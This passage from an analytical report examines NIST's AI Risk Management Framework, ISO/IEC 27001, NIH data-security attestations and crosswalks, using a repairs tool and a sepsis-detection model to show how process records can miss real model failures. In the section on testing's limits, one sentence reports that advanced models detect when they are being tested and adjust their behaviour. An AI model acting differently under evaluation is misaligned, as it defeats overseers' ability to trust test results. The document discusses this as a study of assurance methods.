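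The count also understates the framework's value by giving every subcategory the same weight. A vendor that did the work behind those eight properly and showed the housing association the figures would answer most of the association's questions about the tool. But NIST notes that some organisations may select among the subcategories, so a vendor could leave out all eight and still describe itself as using the AI RMF.

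NIST describes the framework as "outcome-focused" and calls the items in its Core outcomes. Many of these outcomes are states of the organisation, such as having a policy in place, so an organisation can achieve them without producing any evidence about the AI system's actual results.

### What NIST left open, and why

The Core does not specify any tests that an organisation must run, or any datasets, sample sizes or pass marks. The Playbook adds suggestions but no requirements. For Measure, NIST suggests that organisations collect figures such as how often bugs occur, how severe they are and how long repairs take, which would be useful evidence of outcomes. One of its suggested documentation questions is which metrics the organisation has developed to measure the system's performance, and a vendor can answer that by naming its metrics without giving any values.

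NIST advises that if a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe ..." until the organisation can manage those risks. This advice is stronger than anything in the subcategories, and it would cover a repairs tool that had already left a family in a house full of gas. It is less helpful before release, when the vendor has only an error rate and must judge for itself whether that rate is unacceptable.

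The framework has no certificate and no auditor, so nobody outside the vendor checks the vendor's judgement. The independent assessors in Measure 1.3 are optional and work for the vendor. Dhiman notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) that at least one US state law has nevertheless rewarded organisations for using the framework. NIST runs its own testing programmes, but an organisation can adopt the framework without taking part in any.

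In an early concept paper, NIST asked readers whether a structure of Core, Profiles and Tiers would help them manage AI risks. In NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, tiers describe how rigorous an organisation's risk management is. Version 1.0 of the AI RMF has no tiers, so a vendor has no level to report and can describe itself as "aligned" after either a week's work or several years of it.

NIST left so much open deliberately. An appendix lists the attributes it wanted the framework to have, including being voluntary, "pro-innovation", resource-efficient, applicable to any AI technology and compatible with any legal regime. It wanted to offer outcomes and approaches instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements". NIST also argues that acceptable risk depends heavily on the use. A museum's chatbot and a tool that handles gas leaks, for example, need different limits on error rates. Tolerances are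 also likely to change, NIST says, as systems, policies and norms do.

That argument is good against a single threshold for all uses but weaker against thresholds for particular ones. NIST left those to sectors and regulators, and where they have set none, the vendor sets its own. The design suits an organisation managing its own risks better than a buyer checking someone else's. The numbering does help the buyer by giving both sides a common vocabulary. Asking a vendor for its results for Measure 2.11, which covers fairness and bias, is much better than asking it to confirm that its AI is fair.

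NIST also acknowledges that organizations must establish accountability, a suitable culture and the right incentives for risk management to be effective, and that "use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these changes".

### NIST on the limits of measurement

Even a conscientious vendor would find parts of Measure difficult. Besides the lack of agreed metrics, NIST warns that measurements can be oversimplified or gamed, and can miss differences between affected groups. The system's average accuracy could rise because it got better at common problems such as dripping taps, even if it got worse at rare ones such as gas leaks.

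Risk measured early in a system's life can differ from risk measured later, and laboratory results can differ from results in use. When a model comes from another company, the supplier may not disclose how it measured risk, or may have used metrics that do not fit the customer's. NIST also points out that a system meant to replace human work needs a human baseline for comparison, which is hard to establish. The housing association could better judge the repairs tool's miss rate if it knew how many emergencies its own call handlers miss, but it may never have counted them.

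In an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software, NIST describes standards for testing AI software as underdeveloped and considers it impossible to document AI practices as well as those of traditional engineering "for all but the simplest of cases". It also lists the difficulty of deciding what to test. Testing has advanced since NIST wrote this in January 2023, but AI systems have advanced too.

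NIST notes that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. When some risks cannot be measured, a completed set of Measure records can contain careful work and still leave the buyer uncertain. NIST accepts that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts where people cannot yet settle how much risk is tolerable.

### Profiles

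A profile adapts the Core to a particular setting. Some profiles cover a specific use, such as hiring, while cross-sectoral profiles cover a technology or activity that many sectors share. An organisation can also write a current profile of what it does now and a target profile of what it wants to do, then plan how to close the gaps. Profiles could in principle supply the detail that the Core lacks. A profile for housing repairs, for example, might name the emergencies to test and the highest acceptable miss rate. But NIST prescribes no template, and an organisation can set itself an easy target.

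NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, applies across sectors. According to Dhiman, it identifies twelve risk areas that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests more than two hundred actions, each linked to one of the four functions. If the repairs tool runs on a large language model, the profile gives the vendor a useful starting list for Map. The actions are optional, and the vendor picks those that fit its goals and priorities.

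NIST plans a profile for critical infrastructure that will point operators towards specific risk management practices to consider when they use AI. So far, only the concept note of April 2026 exists.

NIST is basing its draft cybersecurity profile on its Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI RMF, and published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. Inside Privacy, a law blog, summarises the profile's three focus areas as securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks that use AI. The draft ranks the Cybersecurity Framework's subcategories by priority from 1 to 3 and points to further reading, but does not give specific instructions for achieving them. Some of its suggestions would fill gaps in an ISO/IEC 27001 system. For example, it recommends that inventories include AI models, keys and data, so a vendor that followed it would be less likely to overlook its model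 files. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's web page, lists the draft's status as "Reviewing Comments".

### The revision and the change of name

NIST had already planned a formal review of the framework by 2028 when the White House ordered a revised version in July 2025. As of December 2026, NIST still describes that version as "in progress", and version 1.0 remains the one to use.

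The order to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion affects the Core directly. The heading of Govern 3 contains those words, Govern 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions, and Map 1.2 mentions demographic diversity. No subcategory mentions misinformation or climate change, although Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, uses none of the listed terms, so NIST could leave it unchanged, but NIST has not announced what it will do. If NIST deletes or renumbers subcategories, an old mapping may no longer match the new text, so a buyer should ask which version a statement of alignment refers to.

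NIST has written "super intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI" since the September 2026 executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). On 9 November, for example, NIST (2026) invited comments on a draft "SI Report" that classifies attacks on machine learning systems and ways to limit the damage. A vendor could use the draft to decide which attacks to try under Measure 2.7. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI". Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds, but NIST's new term also covers ordinary machine learning. A vendor whose brochure cites "NIST guidance on super intelligence" may therefore be selling ordinary machine learning, such as a tool that sorts repair requests.

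## Mapping both frameworks onto a research project

A mapping is a table that pairs a framework's requirements with what a project has done or written down. A company like the repairs-tool vendor might make one for its customers. University researchers also make them, sometimes before they have a working model.

Suppose a team at a US university is training a language model to read hospital notes and flag patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team has 400,000 notes from a partner hospital and also wants patient records from a repository of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. For now, the model will read only old notes. If it works well enough, nurses will see its flags on the wards.

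### Why research teams make mappings

CASC (2025), a coalition of academic computing centres, explains that contracts and data use agreements often require researchers to comply with a security standard before they can access federally controlled data. Until recently this mainly affected universities with defence or NASA contracts, but it now affects many medical researchers too.

NIH (2024) requires everyone who holds data from its controlled-access repositories to protect the data according to NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for universities and companies that handle sensitive federal information. Users outside the US who cannot align with it may use ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002 "as a comparable standard". The rule has applied to human genomic data since 25 January 2025. NIH (2025) extended it to all the controlled-access repositories on its list from 25 February 2026,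 so it covers the sepsis team's records even if they contain no genetic data. NIH proposed a broader policy on controlled-access data in December 2025, which is still under consideration according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes.

NIST wrote both SP 800-171 and the AI RMF, so a grant proposal that promises "NIST compliance" could mean either. SP 800-171 deals only with security, and it is expensive. WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* (2025) describes its 110 controls as time-consuming to put in place and maintain. The University of Miami's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, a web page named after a different NIST document, puts the cost of a suitable computing environment at $100,000 for the first year and $50,000 a year after that.

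The team has to show NIH much less. The lead researcher and an official who can sign for the university both attest that the university has assessed its own systems against SP 800-171, and that it has the controls in place or a plan of action for the missing ones. The University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices for Users* (2025) collects the answers from two webinars in which NIH explained this. In some repositories, the attestation is a check box in the access request. The university keeps the plan and does not have to submit it. The plan has no fixed deadline, though NIH expects universities to close the gaps "without unreasonable delay".

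COGR, an association of research institutions, had asked NIH for more time. COGR's *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) reports that NIH refused but agreed that institutions could "deviate" from controls if they had done their best and had a plan. That was a sensible compromise for universities with six months' notice, but it means that the same attestation can stand for a finished security system or for a list of things to fix. The University of Pennsylvania's *NIH Data Management and Access Requirements for Sharing Genomic Data* adds that NIH is "not currently planning to actively audit compliance". The attestation is therefore a self-declaration, and the evidence behind it stays at the university.

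It still has some force. NIH can take action against researchers and institutions that make misleading statements. Access lasts at most twelve months, and anyone renewing it must report violations and security incidents, according to NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025). Those reports are evidence of outcomes if users notice the incidents and disclose them. Some universities also do their own checks. At Pennsylvania, the research office confirms with IT staff that the proposed computing environment meets SP 800-171 before signing the agreement.

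NIH is stricter with the repositories themselves, which must obtain an independent review of their security. But a repository can prove that it has passed the rule on to its users by sending in a copy of its template agreement with the relevant sections highlighted.

None of this concerns whether the model can recognise sepsis. The access request does have to describe the study's objectives, design and analysis plan, but an NIH committee reviews it before there are any results.

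In the UK, researchers often analyse sensitive data inside a trusted research environment, a secure system from which they cannot remove the data. Staff check any results before the results are released. The operator runs most of the security controls, so a research team there would cite the operator's certificate for many rows of its mapping. The team would still have to fill in the rows about the model itself.

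Funders can also add conditions. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) puts the same security practices into the award terms of people who build or maintain tools for NIH repositories. These developers must report a breach to NIH within 24 hours and send a detailed account within three business days of that report. NIH can suspend their access immediately. The sepsis team is exempt because it is using the data for its own research.

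Finally, some researchers include a mapping in a published paper to show that their method fits the frameworks that companies and regulators use.

### How a team makes a mapping

The sepsis team first sets the scope. The scope covers everything from the hospital's export of the notes to the final test report, including a university computing cluster, six laptops and a firm that labels the notes. It excludes the hospital's own record system and any use on the wards. If the university has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the team must find out whether the certificate covers this cluster or only the central IT department.

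The NIH rule applies to any workstation that downloads, processes or stores NIH data, as the University of Kentucky notes, but not to the rest of the university. A doctoral student's laptop could therefore be subject to the NIH rule without being covered by the university's certificate.

The team then makes two lists, because ISO/IEC 27001 starts from information assets and the AI RMF starts from the harms the model could do. The assets include the notes, the labels, the test set and the model's weights. The model could do harm if it misses a case, raises so many false alarms that nurses ignore it, works badly for some patients, or repeats a passage from a real patient's notes.

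Tracing where the notes go helps with both lists. They go from the hospital to the cluster, out to the labelling firm and back, and into a nightly backup. NIH also expects users to protect any data they derive from its records. Its example concerns genetic data, but a language model can memorise parts of its training text, so it is safer to protect the weights as well.

For each item, the team picks the controls and subcategories that deal with it. For a possible leak, the team would pick access restriction (8.3) and supplier agreements (5.20), and for missed cases, risk tolerance (Map 1.5) and evidence that the model is valid (Measure 2.5). A model that repeats patients' notes needs entries from both frameworks. A team could instead fill in a row for each of the 93 controls and 72 subcategories, but that thoroughness can hide the fact that nobody has asked what could go wrong with this particular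 model.

Every row needs an owner and a record. The owner should be a named person, because often nobody takes responsibility for a task assigned to "the team". The record should be something a reviewer can open, such as version 3 of the test report, dated 12 May, rather than an entry like "testing conducted".

The last step is to mark the gaps. If a row has no record, the team writes "gap", the name of the person who will close it, and a deadline. The team may be tempted to fill the cell with the closest document instead, because a funder may read the table and a gap looks bad. The plans of action under the NIH rule are lists of gaps, and an outsider would probably learn more about a university's security from them than from the tick.

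### What official crosswalks add

A crosswalk pairs the items of one framework with those of another, so a team can reuse its records. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists more than a dozen, some by NIST and others by companies, standards bodies and foreign governments. NIST staff check that each submission describes the AI RMF accurately, links it to a free resource and does not advertise anything. A listing does not imply that NIST endorses the other document or that "either resource comprehensively covers the contents of the other".

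The list contains no crosswalk to ISO/IEC 27001, so the sepsis team has to make those pairings itself. The closest one is Microsoft's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001. It links Map 2.3, which covers test design and data selection, to controls on how an organisation acquires, checks, traces and prepares its data. A team with records for those controls has already done some of the work for Map 2.3.

Other rows are less reliable. NIST's copy of the crosswalk pairs Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, with two controls on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society. The team could satisfy those controls with a written account of who might suffer if the model made mistakes, without doing the evaluation of the model that Measure 2.11 calls for. Measure 2.3 covers performance in conditions like those of real use, but the crosswalk does not pair it with the control on verification and validation,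 where a reader would expect to find test results. It pairs Measure 2.1, on documenting test sets and metrics, with four controls, one of which is about communicating incidents. The crosswalk also has small errors, such as giving the same control two different titles.

A matched row therefore means only that someone judged two pieces of text to be related, so evidence for one may not be enough for the other.

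NIH's use of "comparable" has the same weakness. NIH treats ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 as comparable to SP 800-171 for data users, and to SP 800-53, a larger NIST catalogue of controls, for repositories. But SP 800-171 is a subset of SP 800-53, as CASC points out, so the ISO standards cannot closely match both, and in practice "comparable" means that NIH will accept them.

### The sepsis team's table

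Here are twelve rows from the team's mapping, without the owners' names.

| Requirement | Project record | What a reviewer can confirm | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, clause 4.3: scope | One-page scope statement | It includes the cluster, the laptops and the labelling firm | Whether anyone keeps notes elsewhere |
| Control 5.9: inventory of assets | List of eleven assets | Each asset has an owner, and the model's weights are on the list | Whether the list is complete |
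| Control 5.20: supplier agreements | Contract with the labelling firm | The contract has security terms | Whether the firm's staff keep to them |
| Control 8.3: access restriction | Access list and the latest review | The accounts matched the project's staff on that date | Whether anyone shared a password or copied notes |
| Control 8.10: deletion | Deletion log | The team deleted the files in the log | Whether copies survive in backups |
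| Map 1.1: intended purpose | Two-page statement of use | The model is meant to alert nurses on adult wards, not to diagnose | Whether nurses would use it that way |
| Map 1.5: risk tolerance | Minutes: "detect at least 90% of cases" | The team set the limit before it saw the results | Whether 90% is good enough |
| Measure 2.1: test sets and metrics | Test plan and description of the test set | Which notes and metrics the team used | Whether the labels are right |
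| Measure 2.5: valid and reliable | Test report: 943 of 1,000 cases detected | Running the test again gives the same figure | How the model would do at another hospital |
| Measure 2.10: privacy | Report on attempts to make the model repeat patients' notes | What the team tried, and what came out | What other methods would extract |
| Measure 2.11: fairness and bias | Detection rates by age, sex and ethnicity | The rates for those groups | The rates for any other group |
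| Manage 1.1: whether to proceed | Signed decision to start a trial on two wards | Who signed it and when | What result would have stopped the trial |

A reviewer could confirm everything in the third column and still know fairly little about the model, because only the rows for Measure 2.5, 2.10 and 2.11 contain results from testing it. Even the headline result is incomplete, since a model that flagged every patient would detect all 1,000 cases. The reviewer should also ask how many patients without sepsis the model flagged.

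### Two models with nearly the same table

Suppose the team could have ended up with either of two models, both of which detect 943 of the 1,000 sepsis cases in the test set. Model A works about equally well for all patients. Model B relies heavily on mentions of fever. This works for most patients, but people who take drugs that suppress the immune system, who make up a tenth of the cases, can have sepsis without a fever.

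| Patients with sepsis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| On immune-suppressing drugs (100) | 94 detected, 6 missed | 70 detected, 30 missed |
| All others (900) | 849 detected, 51 missed | 873 detected, 27 missed |
| Total (1,000) | 943 detected, 57 missed | 943 detected, 57 missed |

Model B detects 97% of cases among 90% of the patients and 70% among the other 10%. More than half of the cases it misses are in that 10%.

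The five ISO/IEC 27001 rows would be identical for the two models, since the cluster, the contracts and the access list are unrelated to fever. Both models pass the 90% limit under Map 1.5. The test report for Measure 2.5 contains the same figure for both, and a reviewer who reruns the test will get 943 for each model. The same person signs the same decision for both under Manage 1.1.

The difference between Model A and Model B should appear in the fairness row, Measure 2.11. It would if the team had compared patients by medication, but the team compared them by age, sex and ethnicity. If the people on these drugs are spread fairly evenly across those groups, Model B's rates will look much like Model A's, and the team will have missed the problem despite filling in the row honestly with real test results.

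Finding the 70% would not necessarily mean that Model B fails either. Measure 2.11 calls for the team to document the result, and the limit the team wrote under Map 1.5 applies to all patients together. Model B would have failed a limit of "at least 90% in every group we compare", but only if the team had compared patients by medication.

A ward doctor might well have suggested that comparison if the team had asked, which is a good argument for the subcategories on consulting outside experts, such as Measure 1.3. They call for an activity rather than a result, but here the activity could have changed what the team measured. The minutes of such a meeting would not show whether anyone had mentioned fever.

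The raw results would be more useful to the reviewer. If the team keeps a file with one line per test patient, listing the true diagnosis, the model's output, the ward and the medication, a reviewer can compare groups that the team never thought of. The file is too sensitive to publish, but a reviewer could examine it on the university's cluster. With only a hundred patients in the group, the 70% would be a rough estimate, but chance would be unlikely to explain a gap this large.

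Model B is not clearly worse. The two models miss the same number of patients, and Model B is better for 900 of the 1,000. A hospital that knew about the weakness might choose Model B and have a doctor check everyone on immune-suppressing drugs, but it would not know to do this from the mapping alone.

### Two published alignment sections

The evaluation framework by Raza and colleagues at Canada's Vector Institute scores AI systems on eight dimensions, including safety, fairness and robustness. Its section on ISO and NIST gives six documents a paragraph each, but ISO/IEC 27001 is not one of them. The AI RMF paragraph maps the evaluation framework to the AI RMF's four functions, pairing Measure, for example, with its catalogue of metrics and its scoring procedures. The paragraph does not cover the subcategories, so it would not help a reader find out whether an evaluation had produced the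 results that Measure 2.11 calls for.

Raza and colleagues are suitably modest in their claims, writing that their framework "can support" these standards and calling the alignment "non-exhaustive". They map their framework to the EU's AI Act in more detail, down to individual articles. The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded their work, and they name "an EU reviewer" as one possible reader of the results.

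Under the framework, an independent evaluator reviews each set of results before it joins a shared pool, and independent evaluators re-run 2% of the submissions. These checks help safeguard the scores but do not test the pairings with ISO and NIST. Raza and colleagues concede that the re-runs reduce but do not eliminate the conflict of interest in self-evaluation, that a high score does not guarantee good behaviour in use, and that the framework still needs validation on a range of systems.

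Their scoring also shows how a summary can hide a problem. On the framework's default scale for rates where higher is better, 80% or more is "Excellent" and 60% to just under 80% is "Good". If the sepsis team graded its detection rates this way, Model B would be rated "Excellent" overall and "Good" for patients on immune-suppressing drugs, although it misses three in ten sepsis cases among them. The framework keeps the original figures and scores fairness separately, and its creators want to adjust the thresholds to particular uses, but a reader who saw only the grades would still be misled.

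*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) makes bolder claims. A Policy Card is a computer-readable file of rules for an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as making payments. The card specifies what the agent may do, what it must refer to a person and what it must log. One section uses short codes, such as "MEASURE-1", to link the card to the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. According to the paper, this "enables verifiable compliance".

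A validator program checks, among other things, that each card has at least one code for each of the three frameworks. A card with the code "MEASURE-1" can therefore pass whether or not anyone has measured anything. The codes are also broad. "MEASURE-2" covers thirteen subcategories, so a fairness evaluation and a list of testing tools would get the same code.

One of the example cards is for a clinical triage assistant, similar to the sepsis team's project. The assistant may suggest a routine category only if it has the patient's vital signs, its confidence is at least 0.8, its risk estimate is low and there are no warning signs. It must refer doubtful cases to a clinician and may never make a diagnosis. These rules are sensible, and an auditor could check from the logs whether the assistant followed them.

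The card sets two performance targets. Clinicians should judge 90% of the referrals to be warranted, and a clinician should receive and review the median referral within 15 minutes. Neither target measures how many emergencies the assistant fails to refer. The assistant could meet the first target by referring only the most obvious cases, and the card's AI RMF codes would be the same if it did.

Mavračić, the paper's only author, thanks early reviewers for their comments but reports no outside audit of the mapping. The paper offers the materials "as is", with no guarantee that they are fit for safety-critical use, which is normal for open-source software. It also leaves acceptance by regulators to future work. However, a Policy Card can also be used to block forbidden actions and record violations. A company that used one this way would produce outcome evidence, and those records would be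 far more useful to a buyer than the codes.

### What a mapping is good for

Making the table can improve a project even if no outsider reads it. The sepsis team might discover that nobody is responsible for the test set, which three people have edited since March. When it traces the notes, it might find that the labelling firm's contract does not require the firm to delete its copies. At Measure 2.5, it might realise that every note in the test set comes from one hospital, where the doctors use the same abbreviations.

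These are real faults that a team busy training a model can easily overlook. Mapping is a good way to find them because someone has to write a name or a file in each cell, and an empty cell is hard to ignore. It is much less useful for finding faults in a filled cell, such as a fairness test that compared the wrong groups.

If the team makes its table before the hospital exports the notes, adding each patient's medication to the export may take one email, but after the tests it may take a new data agreement and several more months. By then the team will be strongly tempted to write "age, sex and ethnicity" in the fairness row instead of requesting the medication data.

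## Arguments for and against inferring trustworthiness from process

The sepsis team could fill in its whole table honestly and still choose Model B without knowing its weakness. Readers of such a table must therefore decide how much good records should raise their confidence in the model itself. An assurance case helps by setting out this inference as a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Assurance cases about safety are called safety cases, and some AI companies now write them for their own models.

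### From "managed" to "acceptable"

If the repairs-tool vendor relied on its process alone, its assurance case would look like this.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Top claim: the tool is safe enough to sort the association's repair requests | The four claims below |
| 1. The vendor looked for risks | Risk register, workshop minutes |
| 2. It decided what to do about each one | Treatment plan |
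| 3. Staff carried out the plan | Change records, internal audit report |
| **4. The remaining risk is acceptable** | **The risk owner's signature** |

The records support the first three claims fairly well, which together mean that the vendor managed its risks by this process. The fourth claim does not follow from them. The signature shows that someone at the vendor accepted the remaining risk, but that risk affects the people who live in the association's houses, and the signer is not one of them.

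To justify the step, the vendor would need evidence that its process finds most of the serious risks. Incidents can provide some of it. If eleven of the twelve things that went wrong in the tool's first year were already in the register, the process is probably good at finding risks. If only five were, it probably misses too many. The vendor would also need to show that its estimates of the remaining risk are roughly right by comparing them with test results or with what happened after earlier releases. Someone responsible for the tenants also has to agree to the limit, so the association, not the vendor, would decide whether one missed emergency in 500 is tolerable.

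Estimates made in meetings need particular care. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, point out that using experts, pooling their opinions and combining them with a formal method all raise people's confidence in a safety analysis, and ask whether that confidence is justified. Six engineers who agree on a likelihood of 1 out of 5 may be no more accurate than one engineer guessing, and it is hard to tell without comparing their earlier scores with what happened.

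People sometimes accept a description of a process in place of an estimate of the risk. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, describe a 2009 Australian government programme that paid for insulation in private homes. Four installers died. At the public inquiry, a lawyer asked the responsible minister whether it had been necessary to find out what the residual risk was and how high it was. The minister said no, because the next sentence of the briefing described what officials proposed to do about the risks.

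### Rules on paper and work in practice

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave a reason to doubt even the third claim, that staff carried out the plan. They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because society expects them to, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures work. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly. An organisation that enforced all of them would work less efficiently, and one that openly dropped them would lose support. So it keeps the rules on paper and lets staff work as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

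One sign of decoupling is a lack of data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. A decoupled AI vendor would similarly count its completed risk assessments but not its missed emergencies. According to Meyer and Rowan, accrediting agencies and governments accept credentials at face value because this is more stable than relying on inspection. A procurement form with a yes/no box for ISO 27001 fits that description well.

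Meyer and Rowan took no position, however, on whether such organisations work badly. They thought that people who publicly commit to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out right, and that this might even be the more effective arrangement in the long run.

Meyer and Rowan's theory also suggests a remedy for decoupling, which is to make an organisation's output easier for outsiders to judge. They expected decoupling mainly where this is hard. Where customers can judge the output easily, they inspect it, and the organisation has to keep its work in line with its rules. The trustworthiness of AI is hard to judge at present, but Meyer and Rowan stressed that the ease of judging an output can change. For example, a housing association that asked for the miss rate every quarter would give its vendor a reason to know it. Their article is a theoretical argument with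 illustrations, so fieldwork is needed to establish how common decoupling is among certified companies.

### Auditing the system of control

In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) was sceptical of auditing, the obvious remedy for decoupling. Power argued that auditing spread because of political demands for accountability and control, that organisations increasingly made their work auditable, and that audits cannot easily deliver what people expect of them. An earlier paper by Power described a shift towards the "systems audit", in which the auditor examines an organisation's arrangements for monitoring itself instead of its everyday practice. An ISO/IEC 27001 audit is largely of this kind, although the auditor also watches some staff at work.

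Power also worried that audits can harm the organisations they examine. For example, the vendor's only safety engineer might spend every Thursday updating the risk register for an auditor to read, and have no time to look through the messages that the tool ranked wrongly because no auditor will ask about them.

Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, a combative reply to Power's earlier paper, objects that Power treats all kinds of audit as the same and forgets the members of the public who want better audits. Maltby points out that British product standards help to distinguish safe electrical goods from those that could electrocute people. Maltby also cites a 1997 Ernst & Young audit that revealed lethal dangers to Nike's workers in Vietnam, even though Nike itself had commissioned and paid for it. Audit failures can also come to light, as when the accounting firm Arthur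 Andersen collapsed after failing to detect the fraud at Enron.

These examples are good evidence that audits can be more than a formality, but they give less support for trusting the vendor's certificate. The electrical standards work because a tester can plug in a kettle and see whether it fails, so they are closer to a test of the repairs tool than to an audit of the vendor's management system. The Nike case shows that an auditor can report bad news about a paying client, but only about dangers that the audit covers.

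### Checks that could not have found the problem

A check is informative only if its result would probably have been different if something had been wrong. Rae and Alexander use "probative blindness" to describe a safety activity that gives people confidence "disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They looked for it in the records of four disasters and near-disasters: the insulation programme, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion and two battery failures on Boeing 787s in January 2013.

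The company that made the Boeing batteries scanned every one for defects and rejected fewer than 1%. After the failures, investigators found that the scanners' settings were too coarse to show those defects. The company had also driven a nail into a battery cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this one documented test that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. It had not run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature or on the final design. The firm that designed the electrical subsystem relied on the battery maker's figures, Boeing relied on that firm's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's, so all four organisations endorsed the battery largely on the basis of the same weak test.

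A housing association may rely on a vendor's certificate. The certification body relies partly on the vendor's internal audits, and the internal auditor starts from the risk register. If the register omits a risk, the later checks may well miss it too.

Risk registers can even make matters worse. Early project plans for the insulation programme show that officials knew about concerns over training and workplace safety, but the final risk register included neither, even after two workshops and help from outside consultants. The programme had a full-time risk manager, but the job was to run the risk management process, not to manage the individual risks.

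This criticism applies to tests as much as to paperwork. On Deepwater Horizon, the crew repeated a pressure test on the well, changed the method, and accepted a result that should have counted as a failure. The sepsis team made a more innocent mistake. Its fairness test could not detect the problem because it compared the wrong groups.

Before an accident, it is hard to tell a blind check from a sound one, because a good test of a safe product also leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged. Rae and Alexander worked backwards from disasters, did not study projects where nothing went wrong, and call their explanations "cautious hypotheses". For ordinary projects, they suggest asking how often safety activities lead to significant changes in design or operation. A buyer can ask a vendor the same question. If six risk reviews changed nothing, either the tool was already excellent or the reviews were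 not capable of finding much.

Rae and Alexander write that it makes sense for process standards to require practices known to improve safety. But they are concerned about organisations that come to care more about completing an activity than about its findings.

### What a good process adds to a test

Nobody can test an AI system on every input. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different twenty-word messages. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

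Random sampling solves much of this problem. A vendor that tests 1,500 real emergencies without a miss has good evidence that it meets its limit of one miss in 500, provided that future messages resemble the sample. But that result may no longer apply if the association replaces its gas boilers with heat pumps or the vendor's supplier changes the underlying model. The tool's safety then depends on whether someone at the vendor notices the change, repeats the test and has the authority to withdraw the tool. The quality of the vendor's process therefore provides evidence about the tool's later behaviour that earlier test results alone cannot.

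In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) call for far more outcome evidence than buyers get now, but they also argue that testing has limits. Even a flawless test before release shows only how a model behaved at the time, they write, and models later drift and are used in ways nobody expected. They add that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, which makes the results less reliable. They consider internal governance necessary but not sufficient.

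Records also matter once something has gone wrong. If the tool ranks a gas leak as routine, the association will want to know which version of the model handled the message, what the urgency threshold was and who had approved it. A vendor with good logs can answer within a day and search for similar cases, but without them it may never find the cause. Koch and Wellbrock (2026) argue in *Beyond Task Success*, a synthesis of 24 sources on AI agents, that where a system cannot fully prevent a breach of the rules as it happens, logs may still let someone reconstruct it afterwards. But they find that ISO's and NIST's AI documents do not settle what evidence an organisation must capture to replay a disputed action. A vendor could therefore follow those documents and still keep logs with too little detail to resolve a dispute with a tenant.

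Someone who has to sign a decision may also take more care over it. Power's later article *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* argues that keeping an audit trail shapes the dispositions of the people who keep it, as well as producing accounts for auditors. An engineer might get into the habit of asking for reasons before changing a threshold, or might instead start doing only the work that gets recorded.

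Firms also have an incentive to write less down. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that a risk a firm has documented but not addressed can do it more damage than one it never acknowledged, because regulators, competitors and people suing the firm can use the document. They are discussing published descriptions of AI systems, but a vendor's lawyer might raise the same concern about a risk register. Buyers strengthen this incentive when they reject a vendor for listing an awkward risk.

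Another argument in favour is that the standards set a common minimum. Many faults are simple, like the two former contractors who still had access to the vendor's training data, or a backup that nobody has ever tried to restore. A company can find them by requiring someone to work through a list every year. This helps a company of thirty people with no security specialist a good deal. The benefit is probably smaller for the behaviour of AI systems, where experts agree less on which practices work. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also warn that companies that aim only to comply can end up doing no more than the minimum.

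An outside audit makes it harder for a company to drop its safeguards quietly. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that firms can scale back internal governance while outsiders see little of it, and note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division. A certified vendor that disbanded its security team would at least have to explain this at the next annual audit.

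### Certificates as signals

When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they trust every seller's claims less, and a seller who has paid for quality cannot charge more for it. Economists call this a "market for lemons", and Papakonstantinou and colleagues think AI has become one. A certificate can help if sound vendors are more likely to obtain it than unsound ones.

How much the certificate helps depends on the pass rates of sound and unsound vendors. In an imaginary group of 1,000 vendors, 300 are sound, meaning their tools keep missed emergencies within an agreed limit. Of these, 270 (90%) get the certificate. The table varies the share of unsound vendors that also get it.

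| Unsound vendors that pass | Certified and sound | Certified but unsound | Chance that a certified vendor is sound | Chance that an uncertified vendor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 270 | 630 | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 270 | 420 | 39% | 10% |
| 10% | 270 | 70 | 79% | 5% |

The general rule is:

odds after seeing the certificate = odds before × (pass rate of sound vendors ÷ pass rate of unsound vendors)

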